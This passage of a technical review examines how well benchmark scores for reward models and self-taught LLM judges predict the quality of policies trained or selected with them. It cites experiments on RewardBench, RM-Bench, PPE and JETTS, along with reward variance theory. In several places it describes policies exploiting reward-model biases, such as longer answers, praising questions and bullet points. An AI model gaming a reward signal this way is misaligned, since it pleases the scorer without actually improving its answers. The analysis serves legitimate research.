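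### Does the lead over GPT-class judges survive?

Chen and colleagues' comparison also includes RMB, a reward-model benchmark that uses WildChat prompts and labels from an LLM judge. It tests both pairwise comparisons and best-of-N selection.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (seed) | 84.0 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, released | 90.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 |
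| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Nvidia's 340B reward model | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, best version | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator leads GPT-4o by 3.3 points on RewardBench, trails it by 1.0 on RM-Bench and trails it by 6.8 on RMB. "Matches GPT-4o" is a fair description of the RM-Bench result but not of the RMB result. (The RMB figure is for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the RewardBench figure is for the August version.)

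The evaluator also scored below its seed model on RMB, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, whether tested with pairs or best-of-N. This is surprising because its training prompts, like RMB's, came from WildChat. Possibly the wrong answers in its training pairs differ too much from ordinary answers of varying quality. But Chen and colleagues took some baseline scores from other publications and ran others themselves, so a 1.9-point loss could come from a difference in setup.

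The evaluator does better against scalar models. It scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than INF-ORM and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, both of which beat it on RewardBench. A judge trained on synthetic pairs therefore did about as well as Nvidia's much larger model, which was trained on HelpSteer2's human labels. The evaluator's advantage is mainly in hard accuracy, where it scored 59.7, compared with 56.1 for Nvidia's model and 44.8 for INF-ORM. Part of this advantage probably comes from Llama, which already had a hard score of 54.1 before being trained as a judge.

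Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model, the original Self-Taught Evaluator's closest rival on RewardBench, would be a more direct comparison, but something probably went wrong when it was tested on RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues list it at only 52.5 on the benchmark, which would put the released evaluator 19 points ahead. They also list it at 51.2 in the Safety domain, although it scored 92.8 in RewardBench's Safety section. A model that good at telling refusals from harmful answers is unlikely to fall to the level of guessing on similar pairs.

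The later judges also lose their lead over reasoning models on the harder tests. J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench by 93.3 to 90.6, but R1 wins on RM-Bench by 88.6 to 82.7 and on JudgeBench by 68.9 to 60.0. J1's scores are impressive for a much smaller model, but R1 is the better choice if only accuracy on hard answers matters.

Malik and colleagues' data help explain why RewardBench rankings can be misleading among good models. Across 17 reward models they trained, RewardBench and RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.98. But three of the 17 were deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and their very low scores on both benchmarks inflate the correlation. Among the other 14, it is 0.69. RewardBench is therefore much more reliable at separating broken reward models from working ones than at ranking the working ones.

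### The missing RewardBench 2 results

RewardBench 2 would be a useful test for self-taught judges because most of its prompts are new and it reports each skill separately. Factuality, precise instruction following and math would be the most informative domains. A high score in Focus would mean less, since the wrong answers there resemble those in the judges' training pairs.

The test's format may be one reason that such results are missing. The Self-Taught Evaluator and EvalPlanner were trained to compare two answers, not to choose among four or rate one at a time. The version of J1 that scores answers separately could be run on the test without changes.

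A pairwise judge could use a knockout tournament, but the right answer would then face two opponents instead of three. With independent errors, a judge with 90% pairwise accuracy would score 81% (0.9²), compared with 73% (0.9³) if the right answer had to beat all three. For a fair comparison with scalar models, the judge would have to test the right answer against every wrong one, preferably in both orders. Using both orders takes six judgments per item, or about 10,600 for the 1,763 items outside Ties.

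## How well benchmark scores predict the quality of a policy

Most developers want a judge to get better answers from a policy, either by selecting among its answers or training it. The last premise of the argument for self-taught judges is that a judge with a higher benchmark score will do these jobs better. Researchers have tested this mainly on scalar reward models, by using many of them on the same policy and comparing the results with the models' benchmark scores. The scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. For training, they work well for ruling out reward models that are too poor to use, but are little help in choosing among decent ones.

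### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The most direct test measured policy quality by human votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that differed only in the reward model used to train them. They picked popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart.

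For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 answers from Llama and had every reward model score them. Each reward model's highest-scoring answer was paired with a rejected answer from a random place in its ranking, the same place for every reward model. They then trained a copy of Llama with DPO on each set of 8,000 pairs and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

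The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on the correctness part of PPE, the benchmark introduced in this work. Each pair in that part consists of a right and a wrong answer from the same language model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE correctness | Policy's score from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
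| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (Llama before DPO) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nvidia 340B | 61% | 1172 |

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The best of the nine policies leads the worst by 44 points, so it would win about 56% of votes against it. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, so the four policies that scored below the original Llama may not be worse than it, but training evidently did little to improve them. The reward models used to train three of those four scored 92.0, 92.5 and 93.8 on RewardBench. Park and colleagues' OffsetBias model, whose training pairs resemble those in Chat Hard, produced a clearly better policy than any of those three did.

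Across the nine reward models, RewardBench rank correlated negatively with the human votes. PPE's own measures did better, and the best of them, accuracy on 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, reached a correlation of about 0.77. Scoring each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

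Nine is a small number for estimating a correlation. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.77) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{9-3}}\right) = 0.22 \text{ to } 0.95$$

The true relationship could therefore be weak or nearly perfect. With nine models, any correlation between −0.67 and 0.67 is compatible with no relationship. Removing a single model can also change the result a lot. The correlation between the accuracies and vote scores in the table is about 0.60, but it falls to about 0.33 without Athene 70B.

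The 0.77 is also the best result from at least 74 combinations of measure and prompt category that Frick and colleagues compared. If 74 independent measures had no connection with the votes, the best of them would typically reach about 0.76 by luck. These measures overlap heavily, so the real effect of picking the best is smaller. With ten independent measures, the best would typically reach about 0.54 by luck. Accuracy on human preferences is also the measure one would have expected to work, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

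PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench because its preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Agreement with Arena votes matters to a developer whose users resemble Arena's, but it doesn't show that PPE would beat RewardBench at predicting, say, how well a policy solves mathematics problems.

### What choosing top models does to a correlation

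Frick and colleagues write that the negative correlation has appeared as reward models have improved. Their choice of models could have produced much of it. A narrower range of scores shrinks a correlation, as with the RewardBench 2 comparison. If RewardBench scores and policy quality had a correlation of 0.7 across all reward models, the correlation would be only 0.19 among top models with a fifth of the spread in scores. A sample of nine such models would show a negative correlation about a third of the time.

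Choosing reward models by popularity can make this worse. A model with a middling RewardBench score would be chosen only if people liked it for some other reason, perhaps because it trained good policies, while a model with a very high score could be chosen for its score alone. The sample would then show a negative correlation even if none existed among reward models in general. Tuning to RewardBench would have the same effect, since it raises scores without improving policies. The experiment is good evidence against expecting the best policy from the top model on the leaderboard, but poor evidence that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse.

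### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a much larger group of 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 had trained on example answers but not on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model then picked one answer to every prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its picks.

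The same approximation gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the 113 reward models were variants of one another. The models also covered a wide range of scores, which makes any benchmark look more predictive. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less, and results on the seven tests stopped agreeing. The correlation for a good modern policy could therefore be lower, at least on tests that it mostly passes.

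Accuracy in the Factuality domain was most strongly related to best-of-16 results, and accuracy in the math domain was especially useful for predicting results in mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills in those two domains, so they may still be valuable. Focus tests the ability to spot off-topic answers, which the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs also teach. But improving that ability may not help much in choosing among a policy's 16 answers, because usually all of them will address the question.

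### The same benchmark and PPO

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. For comparison, the version of Tulu 3 that Ai2 trained with DPO scored 60.3.

Nine of the reward models came from the same line of Tulu models as the policy and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, with no visible effect on the policies trained with them, which all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on RewardBench 2.

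Five others were a poor match for the policy. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two had trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. These five scored well on the benchmark, from 65.8 to 72.6, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models was also the best at picking among 16 answers, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. PPO with a deliberately damaged reward model that scored 41.4 on the benchmark produced a better policy.

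"Different lineage" here means only different later training, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model and use the same tokenizer. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. They also found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model or its relatives, which may partly explain the gap. But the evidence about lineage comes from three reward models and one policy, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be for other models.

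Since the researchers published the result for every model, it is possible to recalculate the correlations for different groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench and best-of-16 | RewardBench and PPO | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three damaged ones | 14 | 0.43 | −0.81 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
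| Well matched to the policy | 9 | 0.52 | −0.10 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The positive correlations with PPO depend on the three reward models trained on reversed preferences. Removing only the worst of these, which scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, lowers that benchmark's correlation with PPO from 0.72 to 0.21. Removing all three makes the correlation strongly negative, because the mismatched reward models score high but produce poor policies. Among the nine well-matched models, the policies are so similar that there is little difference to predict, and the correlation is −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49. These results therefore do not show that higher accuracy makes policies worse.

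Across all 17 models, the original RewardBench predicts policy quality about as well as its successor, RewardBench 2. Its negative correlation in the PPE experiment conflicts with this less than it seems to, because that experiment included no damaged reward models. Among decent models, RewardBench 2 looks better at predicting best-of-16 results, but with 9 or 14 such models, the difference could be due to chance.

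Another reason the PPO results are nearly identical is how Malik and colleagues reported them. For each reward model, they tried several settings and kept the policy's best intermediate version. This hides whether a reward model works only with certain settings, or damages the policy if training continues too long. A developer who does only one run might see larger differences.

### Reward models with controlled errors

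Real reward models differ in many ways at once. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this by building ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard, in place of human preferences, with the other nine as imperfect copies. They then optimized the same Llama against each reward model and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

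$$\text{Share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average score that the gold standard gives to a policy's answers. The three policies are the original one (π₀), the one optimized against the imperfect copy, and the one optimized against the gold standard. If these score 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0, for example, optimizing against the copy achieved 75% of the possible gain.

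Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs, as labelled by the gold standard, had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies, but choosing the most accurate of the nine was better than choosing at random. The reciprocal of the resulting policy's rank averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, whereas a random choice would average 0.31.

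These results probably make accuracy look like a better predictor than it is in most real cases. Flipping labels at random adds noise, but it doesn't teach a reward model to prefer long answers or bullet points. The gold standard and its copies also shared a base model with the policy, so the results don't cover cases where the reward model and the policy have different base models.

Wen and colleagues found that ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the test's rank correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. Taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently help. That is mildly good news for public benchmarks, since their makers can't know which policy a developer will train.

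### Benchmarks that claim a better correlation

The makers of newer benchmarks often argue that their scores predict policy quality better than RewardBench's do. RM-Bench's abstract, for example, describes a strong correlation between its scores and policy performance. Liu and colleagues measured this with four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained on their rewards with PPO. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

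The reported p-values, 0.07 for RM-Bench and 0.51 for RewardBench, are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four models in three domains. Even if the 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The analysis also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. A plausible reason is that programs vary less in style, but the exception added another choice to the analysis. The result is encouraging for RM-Bench but falls far short of proving that it predicts policy quality better than RewardBench does.

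A benchmark may predict a policy's quality better when it covers the same subject as the policy's task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, in which reward models pick the most culturally appropriate of four answers in ten languages. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that compares several answers to each prompt. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variance in the policies' results on cultural tests (a correlation above 0.77), while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. CARB also predicted results better in a best-of-16 experiment with 20 reward models.

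Zhang and colleagues' result is the strongest of these for RL training. Their reward models came from various base models, so a benchmark score can still predict policy quality despite differences in lineage. But some of the agreement may come from the shared use of GPT-4o, which helped write CARB's questions and also graded the policies on two of the three cultural tests.

In counseling, the advantage of a specialized benchmark is much less clear. *PRMB* (2026) compares reward models by how closely their best-of-N picks resemble a human counselor's replies, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of textual similarity. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values imply that it compared only nine reward models, so swapping two adjacent models in one benchmark's ranking could account for the entire difference. *Personalized RewardBench*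 (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, also reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-N and PPO results.

### Why best-of-N and RLHF give different answers

Best-of-N closely resembles the test itself, because the policy stays fixed and a mistake on one prompt has no effect on the next. There is also a limit to how far selection can move the policy's output. The usual measure of that distance, the KL divergence, is about

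$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000. A reward model may love some strange kind of answer, but that won't matter in best-of-16 unless the policy happens to write one.

PPO can make unusual answers common if the reward model favors them. For example, if the reward model scores answers slightly higher when they open with praise for the question, the policy will learn to praise questions, including on prompts where the reward model would otherwise have chosen correctly. Consistent errors like this add up over thousands of updates, while random errors tend to cancel out, but pairwise accuracy counts both kinds equally. The penalty for moving away from the original policy limits this effect, and a strong penalty can also make different reward models produce similar policies.

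Which answers a reward model most needs to rank correctly also depends on the training or selection method. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by quality and measured accuracy on pairs from different parts of the range. The most predictive pairs were a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N, but a very good answer and a middling one for PPO, because the policy soon stops writing poor answers. RewardBench's easier pairs, in which a strong model's answer beats a weak model's, are therefore a better guide to the start of training than to its later stages.

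Training a policy on one kind of prompt also affects its answers to other kinds. In the same study, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues ran PPO on all the categories together, so learning from chat or safety prompts could have changed the policy's mathematics.

DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, falls between best-of-N and PPO. The reward model scored only answers from the original Llama, as in best-of-N, so the policy couldn't find the reward model's weaknesses by trial and error. But the preferences still changed the policy's parameters, so a consistent bias in them could affect its answers to new prompts. Results from DPO may therefore be a poor guide to PPO, as Frick and colleagues acknowledge.

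Lai and colleagues found that label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the results of policies trained with generative reward models. Better measures of accuracy may predict policy quality better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that counting only harmful errors usually improves the correlation with RLHF results.

### Self-taught judges as answer selectors

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scalar reward models, and judges that write out their reasoning might behave differently. At least one self-taught judge, the released Self-Taught Evaluator, has been tested directly on answer selection. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included it in JETTS, a Salesforce benchmark that measures how much a judge improves another model's answers.

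JETTS covers mathematics, code and instruction following, with answers from eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes one answer by always taking the most probable next token and nine more by random sampling. The judge compares every pair of the ten answers in both orders, and the answer with the most wins becomes the final one. Zhou and colleagues then calculate the judge's helpfulness:

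$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{perfect}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

Here p is the model's performance when using the judge's picks, the default answer (written without random sampling), or the best of the ten sampled answers. A judge whose picks perform no better than the default answer scores 0, and one that always picks the best answer scores 1. Random picks score below 0 because the sampled answers are worse on average than the default one.

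JETTS also tests beam search, in which the judge compares unfinished answers and the model continues only the most promising ones.

| Judge or reward model | Selecting finished answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Best scalar reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
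| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Best process reward model | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator is modestly useful. If a model got 50% of questions right by default and could get 80% if the best answer were always picked, a judge with a helpfulness of 0.095 would raise its score to about 53%. The Self-Taught Evaluator came close to the best of three scalar reward models, none larger than 27 billion parameters. It did about half as well as Skywork-Critic and Salesforce's own SFR-Judge, which are also built on Llama 3.1 70B. In beam search, it was well behind a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters, which scores individual steps of a solution.

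Some individual results were better than the averages. By selecting among ten answers to each problem, the Self-Taught Evaluator raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 85.7% to 90.1%. On the hardest level of MATH, it raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 18.7% to 26.3%. But taking the most common final answer among the ten, without a judge, gave 90.8% and 25.7%. The judge needs 90 judgments to select among ten answers, each with written reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter model, so it would rarely be worth the computation for mathematics. A majority vote doesn't work for essays or advice, and JETTS found that judges in general helped most with instruction following. For code, most judges gave worse results than the default answer.

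These results agree only loosely with RewardBench. The two sizes of Skywork-Critic differ by about 4 points on RewardBench, but the larger one was more than four times as helpful at selecting answers. The smaller one scored close to the Self-Taught Evaluator on RewardBench but was less than half as helpful. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small judges benefit from RewardBench's stylistic shortcuts, which JETTS limits by taking all the answers to a prompt from one model. The Self-Taught Evaluator's RewardBench score of nearly 90 therefore understates its value relative to a small judge.

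JETTS doesn't show how much self-training contributed to the Self-Taught Evaluator's helpfulness. The only model in the comparison not trained as a judge is Llama 3.1 8B, and the evaluator's seed, Llama 3.1 70B, is missing. Chen and colleagues did compare the evaluator with its seed on the best-of-N part of RMB, and the evaluator scored slightly lower. Its helpfulness in JETTS could therefore come mostly from the seed model.

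### Training a policy with a self-taught judge

JETTS trains no policies and does not include EvalPlanner or J1. The papers that introduced the Self-Taught Evaluator and EvalPlanner report only the judges' accuracy. The results from scalar models suggest that judges like these are probably good enough to train with, because they score well above the range in which a low score predicted a bad policy. But those results give no reason to expect a better policy from a judge that scores 94 than from one that scores 88.

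The model a judge is built on could matter more than either score. The Self-Taught Evaluator, EvalPlanner and most versions of J1 are built on Llama's Instruct models, and reward models with that starting point did badly when used to train Tulu with PPO. A judge that compares answers in words may be less sensitive to its starting model than a scalar reward model is, but Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments don't test such judges.

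Frick and colleagues' method would be a practical way to test this. DPO needs only a better and a worse answer, so a pairwise judge could choose the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders would take 240,000 judgments for 8,000 prompts. PPO would be harder because it normally needs a score for each answer, but the version of J1 that scores answers separately could supply those scores.

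The important test would compare three copies of one policy: one trained with the self-taught judge, one with the judge's seed model, and one with a reward model trained on human labels. It would need many votes, because with about 2,000 votes per policy, Frick and colleagues could not reliably detect differences of less than about 14 points, which is the difference between winning 52% of votes and winning 50%.

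## Why judges with equal accuracy can train different policies

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a judge's scores are, whether the policy would ever write the answers in the test, or why the judge prefers one answer to another. Any of these factors can lead two equally accurate judges to train different policies. The research on score gaps and harmless mistakes includes proofs and controlled experiments, mostly with small scalar reward models. The research on judges' reasons applies more directly to self-taught judges, but its evidence is more limited.

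### Scores that are too close together

PPO and its relatives GRPO and RLOO are policy-gradient methods. They make an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the policy's answers, and the size of the push depends on how far above it is. If a reward model gives all the policy's answers nearly the same score, the pushes are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance:

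$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here y and y′ are two answers that the policy writes independently to the same prompt x. Suppose the policy writes one of four answers, each a quarter of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two invented reward models score the answers as follows:

| Answer | Steep reward model | Flat reward model |
|---|---|---|
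| Best | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| Weak | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Worst | −0.9 | 0.69 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models rank every pair correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. Their scores also cover a similar range, but most of the flat model's range separates the ordinary answers from one that the policy doesn't write. The flat model's reward variance is 0.000125, compared with 0.45 for the steep model. The gaps between its scores for the four ordinary answers are a sixtieth of the steep model's, so the policy takes about 60 times as long to learn the same thing.

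Razin and colleagues prove that training time must increase as reward variance falls. The time that a policy needs for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$$

averaged over the training prompts. In the example, this minimum is about 15 times higher for the flat model. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate one gives a very high score to some good answer. That proof treats the policy as a table with one adjustable number per answer, which is much simpler than a language model.

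More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, the steep model would eventually raise the best answer's probability from 25% to over 99%, while the flat model would raise it only to 29%.

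Razin and colleagues show, however, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, since only the ranking matters. GRPO would also remove the difference in this example, because it divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. Reward variance is therefore more of a concern with training methods that don't rescale rewards for each prompt.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also flattened ArmoRM's scores without changing its rankings, and put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

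| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

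After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Judging by the rank correlations, only six reward models went into these figures, so the 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers also rank the five ordinary models in the same order, so only the sixth model, which was artificially flattened, separates the two explanations. The experiment shows that a flat reward model can train a policy poorly, but not how often flatness explains why real reward models differ.

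High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but the true reward didn't rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. The best of the four reward models also depended on the policy.

Measuring a judge's agreement with quality across many prompts at once can hide a related problem in best-of-N. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes judges whose scores track differences between prompts well but separate the answers to a single prompt poorly. Its experiments cover only answer selection, and it extends the point to RLHF by analogy.

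For a judge that only names a winner, the spread of rewards depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose each of the policy's answers earns +1 if the judge prefers it to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. If the policy wins a share p of the comparisons, the reward variance is

$$4p(1-p)$$

This is 1 when the policy wins half the time, but only 0.08 when it wins 2% of the time. A self-taught judge could train a policy quickly with one set of reference answers and very slowly with another, and its RewardBench score would be the same.

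### Mistakes that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training. An error usually does little harm if the policy rarely produces the answer involved, or if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, since training makes such answers less likely anyway. Giving a bad answer a high score is harmful, but an error can even help training if it gives a mediocre answer too low a score.

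In the simplest version of the theory, the push on an answer y is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and V is the policy's average reward. One of the paper's demonstrations has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%.

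With the true rewards, V is 0. The push on the best answer is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Because the mediocre answer's push is eight times as large, the best answer becomes less likely at first, and the policy gets stuck on the mediocre one for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, V falls to −0.9, the push on the best answer rises to 0.095, and the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.05. The policy then moves straight to the best answer, even though this reward model ranks only 7 of the 10 possible pairs correctly because it gives the mediocre answer the same reward as the three bad ones.

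The paper turns part of this theory into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. For a pair with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the reward model gets credit if

$$r(y^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\, \bar{V}\}$$

where V̄ is the average score that it gives to a sample of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Suppose V̄ is 2.0 and the chosen answer scores 1.2. If the rejected answer scores 1.5, ordinary accuracy counts an error but harm-aware accuracy forgives it, because training would push the policy away from both answers. If the rejected answer scores 2.4, both measures count an error. The new measure has to be calculated separately for each policy, which a public leaderboard can't do in advance.

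The researchers tested the measure by training four small policies with 13 reward models each, again using RLOO and treating ArmoRM as the true reward. The table below, calculated from their published results, gives each measure's rank correlation with the increase in true reward. It also gives the share of the best available increase that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

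| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, ordinary accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improves the correlations for the two Llama policies and barely changes them for the others. Little changes for Qwen3 1.7B Base because it has not been trained as a chatbot. Its answers probably score so low that almost no rejected answer falls below their average, which would make harm-aware accuracy nearly the same as ordinary accuracy. None of the eight correlations is strong. With 13 reward models, a correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55 is compatible with no relationship.

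One reward model in the experiment trained a policy very badly, though neither its ordinary accuracy nor its harm-aware accuracy was unusually low. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, sixth among the 13 reward models, and was the best of them for training OLMo. But when it was used to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the resulting policy beat the untrained version in fewer than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, in the middle of the group.

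Its RewardBench 2 score was low, at 39.0, but a very low score doesn't always identify a bad teacher, at least for small policies. RM-Gemma-2B scored even lower, at 30.6, yet produced the second-largest increase in true reward for both OLMo and the larger Llama. Both kinds of accuracy predicted the results much less well when measured on RewardBench 2's pairs, relabeled by ArmoRM, than on pairs from the training prompts.

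*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the same RLHF recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. Higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better policies, and the researchers considered a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation more decisive than its score.

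### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An LLM judge's written rationale may hint at such errors before training starts. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen during a presentation and feels terrible. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is a cold paragraph about the amygdala. The judge correctly prefers the first but gives the bullet points as its reason. If that is its real reason, a policy trained with this judge will learn to write bullet points, with or without sympathy.

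Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. They take the cases in which a judge picked the right answer and measure the share in which its rationale misses the decisive reason given in a reference rationale. Their fidelity score is the share of all cases in which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \text{Accuracy} \times (1 - \text{Spurious correctness})$$

If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right but gives the wrong reason for 30 of those 75, its accuracy is 75%, its spurious correctness is 40% and its fidelity is 45%.

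They compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, with RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to reason about which answer is better.

| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE preferences | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

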